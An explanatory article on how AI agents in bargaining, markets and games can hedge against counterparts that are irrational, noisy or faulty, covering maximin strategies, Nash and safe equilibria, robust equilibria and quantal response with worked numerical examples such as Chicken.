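# How AI agents should hedge against counterparts that may be irrational or broken

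## What does an agent risk by assuming that its counterpart is rational?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of more than one party. AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with some freedom over how they do it, face such decisions when they haggle over a price, place an order in a market or play a hand of poker. An agent has to choose a strategy before it knows much about its counterpart, which is any other party whose choices affect how well the agent does. The usual simplifying assumption is that the counterpart is rational, meaning that it knows what it wants, forms a view of what everyone else will do, and picks whatever serves it best. If that assumption is completely wrong, the agent loses nothing in some games but loses far more than it stood to gain in others.

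### Games, strategies and guarantees

A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player under every possible combination of actions (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants the outcome, and it need not represent money.

The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a small betting game. Hider puts his hands behind his back and holds either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it.

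A pure strategy takes one action for certain. If Chooser uses one, a Hider who knows which hand she will pick can use the other and leave her with nothing. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. Suppose she picks left with probability x. Her expected payoff, the probability-weighted average of the possible payoffs, is x if the coin is on the left and 2(1 − x) if the coins are on the right. Her worst case is the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal, at x = 2/3. She then expects two thirds of a coin whatever Hider does. Picking left with probability 2/3 is her maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff, and the expected payoff of 2/3 that it guarantees is her safety value.

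Hider can do the same sum from his side. If he uses the left hand two times in three, his expected loss is 2/3 whichever hand she picks. The two figures agree because the game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they agree in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. His minimax theorem states that such a game has a value V for which

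$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = V = \min_y \max_x u(x,y),$$

where x and y range over the two players' mixed strategies and u is the first player's expected payoff. The first player can guarantee herself at least V, and the second can hold her to at most V.

A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash showed that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, as long as players may randomize among their actions.

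Karlin and Peres prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are maximin strategies. At an equilibrium, the opponent is best-responding, and since the opponent's gain is the player's loss, that response is also the worst the opponent could do to her. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore already her worst case, and an opponent who makes mistakes, breaks down or is malicious cannot push her below it.

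This is why an opponent's rationality matters so little for safety in chess-like or two-player poker-like contests, though it still affects how much a player can earn. If a Hider holds two coins in his right hand every time, Chooser's equilibrium strategy still earns 2/3 against him, while picking right every time would earn 2. The extra 4/3 is exploitation, the amount a player earns above the equilibrium payoff by responding to an opponent's flaws. But picking right every time is risky, because a Hider who caught on could switch hands and leave her with nothing. A strategy's exploitability is how far below the value of the game the best counter-strategy can push the player's payoff. It is 2/3 for "always right", 1/6 for a fair coin toss between the hands, and zero for the equilibrium strategy. Poker researchers have found ways to gain a lot from exploitation while accepting only a little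 exploitability.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Most bargaining and trade are general-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or lose together. In such games, a counterpart that pursues its own payoff usually does the agent less harm than it could. The agent's equilibrium payoff is therefore what it can expect if the counterpart also plays its equilibrium strategy, not the least it could get.

Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a neat example with two players named Alfa and Beta. Alfa's payoff comes first in each cell.

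| | Beta plays a | Beta plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Alfa plays a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Alfa plays b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, Alfa plays a three times in four, Beta tosses a fair coin, and they expect 3 and 4 respectively. But Alfa could also toss a fair coin and expect 3 whatever Beta does. If he sticks to his equilibrium strategy and Beta plays b, he expects only 2. Beta need not be foolish or spiteful to play b, since both of her actions give her an expected 4 against Alfa's equilibrium strategy. That strategy therefore exposes Alfa to a risk without raising his expected payoff. Game theorists noticed such cases early. John Harsanyi held that players should use their maximin strategies in them, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned the same way, though they were less sure.

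The guarantee also fails when there are more than two players. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. "All pick 0" is an equilibrium because a player who switches to 1 alone gets nothing. But two players who switch together double their payoffs and leave the others with nothing, and a single player who picks 1 by mistake while the rest pick 0 wipes out everyone's payoff. Nash equilibrium rules out deviations that benefit a player acting alone, but it doesn't limit how much a deviation can hurt the other players. Making all the payoffs sum to zero wouldn't help, because with three players, two can still gain at the expense of the third.

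Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they all reason perfectly. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if they both choose the first of two options, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Ann is certain that Bob will choose the second option, so she chooses it too. Bob is certain that Ann will choose the first, so he chooses the first. Each made the best choice given what they believed, but both get nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, equilibrium play requires the players to have correct beliefs about one another's choices, and being rational does not give them those beliefs. It is hard to see how they would get them in a game they play only once.

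### A worked case: Chicken

The game of Chicken gives a numerical example of this risk. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each must swerve or go straight. The payoffs below come from *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Agent goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

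There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one for each way of having one driver swerve and the other go straight. There is also a mixed one. Let p be the probability that the counterpart swerves. Swerving earns the agent −(1 − p) on average, and going straight earns p − 10(1 − p). The agent is willing to mix only if these are equal:

$$-(1-p) = p - 10(1-p),$$

which gives p = 0.9. By symmetry the agent also swerves with probability 0.9. Each driver then expects −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred.

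The maximin strategy is to swerve every time. Against a counterpart that goes straight, the agent loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so any probability of going straight lowers the expected payoff it can guarantee. Always swerving guarantees at least −1, which is the safety value.

What the agent actually earns depends on whom it meets:

| Agent's strategy | Counterpart swerves with probability 0.9 | Counterpart always swerves | Counterpart always goes straight |
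|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Swerve with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| Always go straight | −0.1 | +1 | −10 |

Every strategy earns the same against the equilibrium driver, because that driver's mix leaves the agent indifferent. An agent that completely trusted its counterpart to play this mix would therefore have no reason to prefer one row to another, and could end up in the bottom row as easily as the top. Against the driver who always goes straight, the strategies earn different amounts. The equilibrium strategy loses 1.9 on average, almost twice the loss from swerving, and more than half of that comes from the one time in ten that the agent also goes straight.

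Judging from this table, always swerving may be the best choice against a counterpart that never adapts. But a counterpart that works out what the agent is doing will go straight every time, and the agent will get −1 instead of the −0.1 it would have got from the mixed equilibrium. Maximin strategies have this problem in general-sum games because they guard against a counterpart that wants to harm the agent, which can let one that is merely self-interested take most of the available gains.

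The driver who always goes straight need not be irrational either, because going straight is part of an equilibrium in which the other driver gives way. If each driver expects that the other will give way, both go straight and get −10, although each could have guaranteed −1 by giving way. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out more generally that strategies taken from different equilibria can combine to leave players below their safety values, while a maximin strategy keeps its guarantee whichever strategy it meets.

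### Five kinds of counterpart

The term "irrational" is too broad to help someone design an agent. At least five kinds of counterpart are worth telling apart, because a protection that works against one may be useless or wasteful against another.

A rational counterpart chooses its best response to what it expects the agent to do. Some AI agents, such as poker programs that compute approximate equilibria before a game, come close to this in narrow settings.

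A noisy counterpart tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses a worse one. Language models can easily behave like this because they commonly generate text by drawing at random from likely continuations, so the same situation may produce a sound offer one time and a poor one the next.

Other counterparts predictably make the same mistake, like the Hider who always uses his right hand. Training may leave a model with an unintended habit, such as splitting the difference whenever talks stall, and every copy of the model will then have it.

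A stubborn counterpart makes one demand and never accepts less. An AI agent may do this simply because its owner gave it a minimum price and no authority to go lower.

A counterpart may also be faulty or hostile, in which case the agent cannot rule out any action by the counterpart, including the most damaging one. An AI counterpart can end up this way because of a bug, a lost connection, or an attacker who plants instructions in the text it reads.

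An agent can rarely tell from one action which kind of counterpart it has met. A driver who goes straight at the bridge could be any of the five kinds: a rational one who expects the agent to swerve, a noisy one who went straight by mistake, a flawed one with a bad habit, a stubborn one, or one who wants the crash.

A counterpart may also seem irrational only because the observer doesn't know its goals. Ganzfried notes that it may have a different model of the game, as when a defender and an attacker put different values on the same target. Halpern's example is file-sharing on networks such as Gnutella, where sharing exposed a user to legal risk and used up bandwidth without improving his own downloads. Studies found that almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, and that the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. The people running those hosts were irrational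 under the obvious payoffs, but not if they enjoyed providing music to everyone else. An AI agent may likewise be working to a deadline or an owner's preference that nobody else can see.

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy can lose a lot by misjudging what its counterpart wants. In a mixed equilibrium, the agent's probabilities make the counterpart indifferent between its options, so they depend on the counterpart's payoffs. Suppose the other driver lost only 2 in a crash instead of 10. The agent's equilibrium strategy would then be to swerve half the time, even though its own payoffs had not changed, and it would lose 5.5 on average against a driver who always went straight. Mistakes about the counterpart's payoffs don't affect the maximin strategy because, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven note, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to find it.

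The counterpart may also have computed a different equilibrium, or only an approximate one. Ganzfried doubts that this is irrational, because many games have several equilibria and finding even one is computationally hard. Two AI agents running different solvers, or the same solver from different starting points, could disagree without either having made an error. Sometimes an exact answer isn't worth the effort of computing it. Halpern imagines a bet in which a player wins $10 for correctly saying whether a very long number is prime, loses $10 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to guess. A textbook rational player would give the right answer, but most people would take the dollar, and an agent that pays for its own computing time might well do the same.

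In some games, the textbook rational player is even a poor benchmark. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When the game is repeated for a known, fixed number of rounds, the equilibrium is to defect in every round. Halpern observes that people in experiments often cooperate throughout and end up much better off than players who always defect.

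### Two costs to balance

An agent can therefore lose by trusting its counterpart too much or too little. In Chicken, an agent facing a driver who never swerves loses 0.9 more than necessary if it plays the mixed equilibrium, and 9 more than necessary if it goes straight. But an agent that guards against a counterpart that would have behaved sensibly can forgo gains far larger than the loss it was trying to avoid. Ismail shows this by adding one action to the game of Alfa and Beta. A player who chooses it gets 0, and a player who meets it while doing anything else loses a tiny amount, say 0.01. The old equilibrium survives and is still worth 3 to Alfa and 4 to Beta. But the new action is now the maximin strategy for both, since it guarantees 0 and every other action risks −0.01. If Alfa plays it, he gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 0.01 that would occur only if Beta chose the new action, which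 a self-interested Beta would have no reason to do.

Caution doesn't always reduce an agent's payoff this much. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which two maximin players each earn strictly more than they would in any equilibrium. They prove that such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, and that the advantage survives small changes to the payoffs. The payoffs therefore determine the size of each loss, and an agent that knows them can calculate both before it plays. But it can't calculate from the payoffs how likely it is to meet a counterpart that will harm it. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium includes that probability in its definition.

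## How should an agent play if its counterpart is rational only with some probability?

An agent can use Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, which assumes that the counterpart chooses rationally with probability 1 − q and may do anything with probability q. The agent picks the strategy that earns the most given both possibilities. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when q is 0, and the agent plays its maximin strategy when q is 1. Raising q slightly above 0 can change the agent's play completely or not at all, depending on the game.

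### Splitting the counterpart in two

Suppose first that there are two players and only the counterpart's rationality is in doubt. The agent can treat the counterpart as two separate players. One is rational and pursues the counterpart's own payoff, and the other is a saboteur who tries only to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent meets the rational one with probability 1 − q and the saboteur with probability q, and it has to choose without knowing which one it faces.

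Let u be the agent's expected payoff and v the counterpart's. A safe equilibrium consists of a strategy x for the agent, y for the rational counterpart and z for the saboteur, such that

$$x \in \arg\max_{x'} \,\big[(1-q)\,u(x',y) + q\,u(x',z)\big], \quad y \in \arg\max_{y'} v(x,y'), \quad z \in \arg\min_{z'} u(x,z').$$

The general definition gives each player its own q, so that each side can doubt the other.

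With more than two players, the model must specify whom the saboteurs want to hurt, because an action that hurts one player may help another. Ganzfried therefore designates one player as the agent and gives every other player some probability of turning against it. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, object that this "main" player is artificial. That is true in a model of a whole market, where everyone may distrust everyone else, but someone building a single agent can treat that agent as the main player.

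The split also proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, because the agent, the rational counterpart and the saboteur are three players in a game with finitely many actions, and Nash's theorem guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium. With n players, splitting everyone except the agent gives a game with 2n − 1 players, and the theorem still applies for any values of q.

Ganzfried proves that finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, because it lies at the end of a path that a computer could follow step by step, but the path may be too long to follow in practice. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Computing a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, and a safe equilibrium at q = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, so a method that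 works for every q must also find Nash equilibria. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven note, nobody knows an algorithm for mixed Nash equilibria whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, even for two players, whereas linear programming finds maximin strategies efficiently.

This result describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the game, and small games are often easy to solve. Ganzfried gives exact algorithms for two-player and n-player games, and approximate algorithms for games too large to solve exactly. The split game is an ordinary game, so a designer can also use existing methods to approximate its Nash equilibria.

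In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent doesn't need to hedge this way, because the rational counterpart and the saboteur have the same goal. The agent's equilibrium strategy is therefore the same for every q.

### Chicken with an unreliable driver

The game of Chicken shows how the definition works when the two goals differ. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10.

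The saboteur always goes straight, since this costs a swerving agent 1 and an agent going straight 11. Let r be the probability that the rational counterpart goes straight. The agent then faces a driver who goes straight with total probability q + (1 − q)r. In the ordinary mixed equilibrium, the agent was willing to mix only because the other driver went straight exactly one time in ten. That still holds, so

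$$q + (1-q)\,r = 0.1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \frac{0.1-q}{1-q}.$$

The agent still has to swerve with probability 0.9, or the rational counterpart would not be willing to mix. The agent's strategy therefore stays the same as q rises from 0 to 0.1, while the rational counterpart goes straight less often, exactly offsetting the saboteur.

Above 0.1, this no longer works because r cannot be negative. The saboteur alone makes going straight too dangerous, so the agent always swerves. The rational counterpart takes advantage by always going straight.

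| q | Rational counterpart goes straight | Agent swerves | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The agent's payoff falls from −0.1 to −1 at the threshold, mostly because a rational driver knows that the agent will give way, and very little because of the saboteur. At q = 0.11, the rational driver accounts for nearly nine tenths of the loss.

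The table shows only one family of solutions. At q = 0.05 there are two more safe equilibria. In one, the agent always goes straight and the rational counterpart always swerves, which earns the agent 1 − 11q, or 0.45, although it crashes one time in twenty. In the other, the agent always swerves, the rational counterpart always goes straight, and the agent gets −1. These are the pure equilibria of ordinary Chicken with some doubt added, so the agent still has to know which one the counterpart has in mind. Above q = 0.1 the agent no longer has this problem, because the only equilibrium left is the one in which it always swerves, which favors the counterpart.

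The calculation also assumes that the rational counterpart knows q. If it instead doesn't know that the agent distrusts it, and goes straight one time in ten as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, the agent faces a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9q. This is above 0.1 whenever q is positive, so the agent should always swerve. It then expects −0.145 at q = 0.05 and −0.28 at q = 0.2, compared with −0.1 and −1 in the safe equilibria of the table. Disclosing a slight doubt therefore helps the agent a little, while hiding a serious one helps it much more.

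A credible commitment would help even more. If the agent could show its counterpart a program that goes straight slightly more than one time in ten, a rational counterpart would always swerve, and the agent would expect roughly 0.1 − 2q. At q = 0.11 this is −0.12, compared with −1 for always swerving, and it stays higher until q reaches 0.55. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because once the rational counterpart always swerves, an agent with q above 0.1 would rather swerve too. So an agent that could revise its program at the last moment would lose the benefit.

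### What the definition assumes

The saboteur stands in for arbitrary play by always doing the worst thing possible for the agent. As long as the rational counterpart plays its part of the equilibrium, the agent's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least the equilibrium expected payoff, whatever the counterpart does in the fraction q of cases where it isn't rational. No other strategy could guarantee more, because the agent and the saboteur have directly opposed interests and the minimax theorem applies to that part of the game.

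Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how the counterpart fails. A car with a jammed steering wheel goes straight every time, so in Chicken the worst case is also a plausible fault. A language model that garbles its offers is much less likely to make the most damaging one every time. If the unreliable driver tossed a coin instead of always going straight, that would add only q/2 to the probability of meeting a driver who goes straight, and the agent could keep playing its mixed strategy until q reached 0.2.

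A designer who has records of how counterparts fail can therefore replace the saboteur with a model fitted to those records. Poker researchers use this idea in the restricted Nash response. The guarantee then holds only if the model is right, so this approach makes most sense when there are many records and the faults don't come from an attacker who could change tactics.

The designer also has to estimate q, because the theory covers how to use the number but not how to obtain it. In Chicken, a small change in q near the threshold can change the agent's strategy. The agent plays the mixed strategy if its designer sets q at 0.09, but always swerves if the designer sets it at 0.11. A few hundred past encounters would not be enough to distinguish reliably between those two values.

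Not every game has such a cliff. Here is one that Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, uses for another purpose, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Counterpart plays left | Counterpart plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Agent plays bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent tosses a fair coin, the counterpart plays left one time in five, and the agent expects a payoff of 52. If the counterpart has probability q of being a saboteur that always plays right, the rational counterpart can offset this by playing left more often, with probability 0.2/(1 − q), until it always plays left at q = 0.8. Up to that point, the agent's strategy and expected payoff don't change. Beyond it, the agent always plays bottom and expects 60 − 10q, which falls from 52 to the safety value of 50 as q rises to 1. A designer facing this game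 hardly needs to estimate q. It would be sensible to solve the game for several values of q before trying to measure it.

### Games in which caution is nearly free

Tennenholtz's own approach does not use q. He asks how much of its equilibrium payoff an agent can guarantee without relying on anyone else's rationality. If the agent can guarantee nearly all of that payoff, it can simply play its maximin strategy.

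He starts with two agents that must each send a message over one of two lines. Suppose the fast line is worth 10 to an agent that has it to itself, the slow line is worth 8, and both values halve if the agents choose the same line. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent uses the fast line two-thirds of the time and expects about 6.67. But an agent that keeps to this strategy averages only 6 if the other always uses the fast line. The maximin strategy uses the fast line four-ninths of the time and gives the same expected payoff of about 6.67 whatever the other agent does.

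Tennenholtz proves that the guaranteed and equilibrium payoffs are equal in every game with two players and two actions each, provided that the maximin strategy mixes both actions, that neither player has a dominated action (one that is never better than the other and sometimes worse), and that a player's two actions never pay the same against the same choice by the other player. When the maximin strategy uses a single action, the result can fail. In his counterexample, the game in the table above, the maximin strategy guarantees 50 and the equilibrium pays 52. Chicken is also outside the theorem because its maximin strategy uses a single action, and there the gap between −1 and −0.1 matters much more.

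With many players, the aim is only to guarantee a fixed share of the equilibrium payoff. When a large number of agents share two lines and the slower one is at least half as fast as the other, an agent can guarantee 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff by choosing the slower line more often than the faster one, the reverse of how the agents divide in equilibrium. For two lines of any speeds, it can guarantee at least three quarters.

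A cautious agent can guarantee itself a smaller share of its equilibrium payoff in auctions. Tennenholtz considers a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, with bidders' values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each of n bidders bids (n − 1)/n of what the item is worth to it. A bidder that assumes its rivals will bid the full amount the item is worth to them can be sure of only about 37 percent of its equilibrium payoff when there are many rivals. Its best bid is still the equilibrium bid, so the agent has no reason to bid differently here, even if it expects a much lower payoff.

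These percentages depend on which equilibrium is the benchmark. When a game has several, Tennenholtz compares the guarantee with the equilibrium that gives the agent the lowest payoff. Suppose two agents must choose a leader from two candidates, and each gets 10 if they vote for the same candidate and 0 otherwise. The maximin strategy is to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 5, the same as the mixed equilibrium. By this measure, the agent loses nothing by playing safe. But two agents that agreed would get 10 each, and an agent that tosses a coin gives up half of that on average, even when its counterpart is completely predictable.

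### Slips, ambiguity and uncertain payoffs

In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a much milder way of allowing for error. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must remain a best response when the others sometimes take an action they did not intend, with a probability that shrinks toward zero. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that Bob chooses A by mistake, Ann does better with A, so this equilibrium fails Selten's test.

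Trembling-hand perfection is little help against a counterpart that fails five percent of the time. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, express the probabilities of slips as infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. All three equilibria of Chicken survive slips that rare, including the one in which the agent always goes straight. The test can rule out fragile equilibria, but it cannot make an agent more careful as its counterpart becomes less reliable.

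Economists have also studied players who cannot assign probabilities to what others will do, a condition they call ambiguity. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, analyze a player who has a belief about the others but does not fully trust it. In the simplest version, and with q for the weight of the doubt, the player values an action at

$$(1-q)\,E + q\,\big[\alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\,M\big],$$

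where E is the action's expected payoff under the belief, m and M are its worst and best possible payoffs, and α measures pessimism. In equilibrium, the strategies that a player believes the others will use must be best responses for them. Eichberger and Kelsey explain the remaining weight as doubt about the others' rationality, or about whether the player has understood the game.

With α = 1, the formula gives the same threshold in Chicken as safe equilibrium does. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, as it was for the driver who tosses a coin. α is therefore a convenient way to give the worst case less weight when there is no data for a better model, although someone has to choose its value. Human players also show optimism. Eichberger and Kelsey cite an experiment by Asen Ivanov in which more subjects sought ambiguity than avoided it.

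A drawback of the formula for software agents is that it values each action separately, in a model where players do not randomize. In the game where Chooser picks one of Hider's hands, a completely doubtful and pessimistic Chooser values both hands at 0, because either could be empty. She would see no benefit in mixing them, although mixing could guarantee her two thirds of a coin on average. Safe equilibrium accounts for this benefit, because its saboteur has to commit to a strategy before the agent's random draw.

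The ambiguity model can, however, help select an equilibrium. In a joint project where more effort by one member benefits the others and makes them want to work harder too, there may be one equilibrium with low effort and another with high effort. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that with enough doubt only one equilibrium remains, with low effort if everyone is sufficiently pessimistic and high effort if everyone is sufficiently optimistic. Their proof that an equilibrium exists covers only games of roughly this kind. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) later proved existence in full generality for their own version of equilibrium under ambiguity.

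In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas addressed uncertainty about payoffs. In their robust games, as Lanzetti and colleagues describe them, payoffs depend on an unknown quantity, and each player best-responds to the others' strategies assuming the worst possible value of that quantity. If the agent in Chicken knew only that it would lose between 10 and 20 in a crash, it would assume a loss of 20, and would be willing to randomize between swerving and going straight only if the counterpart went straight one time in twenty. This approach is useful when an agent is unsure what its owner stands to lose. It doesn't protect against a counterpart that departs from its equilibrium strategy, because robust games still assume that everyone plays as predicted.

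### Doubt as a distance from expected play

Lanzetti and colleagues let the counterpart deviate from its equilibrium strategy by a limited amount. In their strategically robust equilibrium, each player draws a ball around the others' equilibrium play, containing every strategy within some distance δ of it, and chooses the strategy that does best against the worst member of the ball. In symbols, if p is player i's strategy, the bar marks equilibrium strategies, and B is the ball around what the others do, then

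$$\bar p_i \in \arg\max_{p_i} \; \min_{\sigma \in B_\delta(\bar p_{-i})} u_i(p_i,\sigma).$$

A radius of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a large enough radius gives maximin play.

Lanzetti and colleagues measure distance by optimal transport, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between actions. The designer decides how far apart the actions are, so a seller that quotes 99 instead of 100 can count as deviating much less than one that quotes 1. The same δ can therefore allow for frequent small errors or rare large ones. Safe equilibrium can't represent this difference, because its saboteur can choose any action equally easily. They also prove that finding their equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

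Their main example is a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. This is excellent for the car unless the family crosses, in which case the car gets −50 and the family −100. The maximin strategies are for the car to stop and the family to wait, so neither moves. The sensible outcome is for the car to slow down while the family waits, but this is neither a Nash equilibrium nor the maximin outcome. When all distances between actions equal 1, it becomes a strategically robust equilibrium at δ = 0.03 and is the only one from δ = 0.11 to 0.65. Slowing down also gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed once 3 percent of pedestrians cross when they should wait.

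Safe equilibrium seems to provide some robustness against out-of-equilibrium play, although Lanzetti and colleagues say that it cannot. If only the counterpart is in doubt, the agent's safe-equilibrium strategy maximizes its worst-case payoff when a fraction q of the counterpart's play is replaced, possibly with actions that a rational counterpart would never take. If the distance between any two different actions is 1, every such replacement lies inside a ball of radius q around the rational counterpart's strategy. The ball is only slightly larger than the set of these replacements, because its adversary can choose which part of the play to replace. For example, if a rational counterpart does something harmful 10 percent of the time and q is 0.05, a saboteur can raise this to 14.5 percent, and an adversary with a ball of radius 0.05 can raise it to 15 percent. In Chicken, the two concepts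 have the same threshold of 0.1 if only the agent is cautious.

The results change when both drivers are cautious. If each uses a ball of radius δ, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 0.1 − δ and has an expected payoff of −10(0.1 − δ)² when the other plays as expected. This is better for both than −0.1. When δ is above 0.1, both always swerve and get 0. They also both swerve and get 0 under safe equilibrium if each driver's q is above 0.1 and both turn out to be rational.

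Lanzetti and colleagues find this effect in several standard games and call it "coordination via robustification". In one, a worker decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. At the Nash equilibrium, the worker's payoff is 5 and the employer's is −2.5. When both players use a radius of 0.25, the payoffs rise to about 5.6 and 0.6, because the worker shirks less and the employer inspects less. Lanzetti and colleagues report similar gains when two people share the cost of a public good and when two drivers choose routes through a congested network.

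In these small games, each player's caution happens to suit the other, and all players are equally cautious, but a designer usually controls only one agent. In Chicken, if both drivers use a radius just above 0.1, each earns 0. If the counterpart is an ordinary best-responder, the same caution earns the agent −1.

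## What if the counterpart makes ordinary mistakes rather than arbitrary ones?

A careless seller is more likely to turn down a bid one dollar above her minimum than a bid a thousand dollars above it. Economists model such mistakes with quantal response, in which a player usually picks better actions and makes a mistake less often the more it would lower the player's payoff. An agent that can rely on this pattern needs much less caution than one that prepares for a saboteur.

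### Mistakes that get rarer as they get costlier

Most applications use the logit form of quantal response. If v(a) is the counterpart's expected payoff from action a, it chooses a with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda v(b)}}.$$

The number λ is the counterpart's precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the counterpart's play approaches a best response. When two actions differ in payoff, each unit of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by e^λ, which is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and 20 when λ = 3. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) trace the idea in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and answered less consistently when the difference was small.

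Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide and offers the counterpart x of them. Accepting gives the counterpart x and rejecting gives it nothing, so it accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λx)). The agent keeps 10 − x if the counterpart accepts and gets nothing otherwise.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance, λ = 1 | Agent expects | Chance of acceptance, λ = 3 | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
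| 1 | 73% | 6.6 | 95% | 8.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.0 | 99.8% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.7 | 99.99% | 7.0 |

A perfect reasoner would accept any positive amount, so an agent that trusted its counterpart completely would offer almost nothing. The noisy counterparts in the table would reject that offer about half the time. As the counterpart gets noisier, the best offer rises from about 1.1 when λ = 3 to about 2 when λ = 1. But once λ falls to 0.2, the agent should offer nothing, because the counterpart's answer hardly depends on the money.

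In this game, a rough estimate of λ is good enough. If the agent offers 2 and λ is 3, it loses 0.6 compared with the best offer. If it offers 1.1 and λ is 1, it loses 0.4. With an offer of 0.01, it would lose 2.0 if λ is 1 and 3.5 if λ is 3. The drawback of offering 2 is that a perfect reasoner also gets 2 units, when it would have accepted 0.01.

Under the formula, the counterpart rejects a positive offer at most half the time, so an agent needs a different model for a counterpart that refuses low offers on principle.

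### When players allow for one another's mistakes

The agent could work out its best offer directly because the counterpart moved last and saw the offer. If both sides act at once, how often each makes a given mistake depends on what the other is likely to do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium for this case, called a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the other players' choice probabilities. The players choose imprecisely, but they are right about how often everyone else will choose each action. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

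In Chicken, two drivers with λ = 1 each go straight about 22 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in the mixed Nash equilibrium. An agent that makes no mistakes should always swerve when it meets either driver.

A small allowance for error can change play much more in a game with several moves. In the centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which enlarges the pot and lets the other player take the larger share. Player A can take $4 at once and leave B $1. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave A $2. Reasoning backward from the last move implies that A should take the $4 immediately, but Goeree and colleagues report that players in laboratory experiments do so less than 10 percent of the time. If A could take $16 after B also passed, A would do better on average by passing if B had more than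 a one-in-seven chance of passing, by mistake or otherwise.

### Players who stop thinking too soon

Quantal responders have correct beliefs about others but choose imprecisely. Level-k models instead assume that players choose precisely but stop too early when working out what others will do. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all and might choose at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

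The usual illustration is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick 33 and level-2 players pick 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). An agent that expects an average of 37 should pick about 25, and would probably lose if it picked 0.

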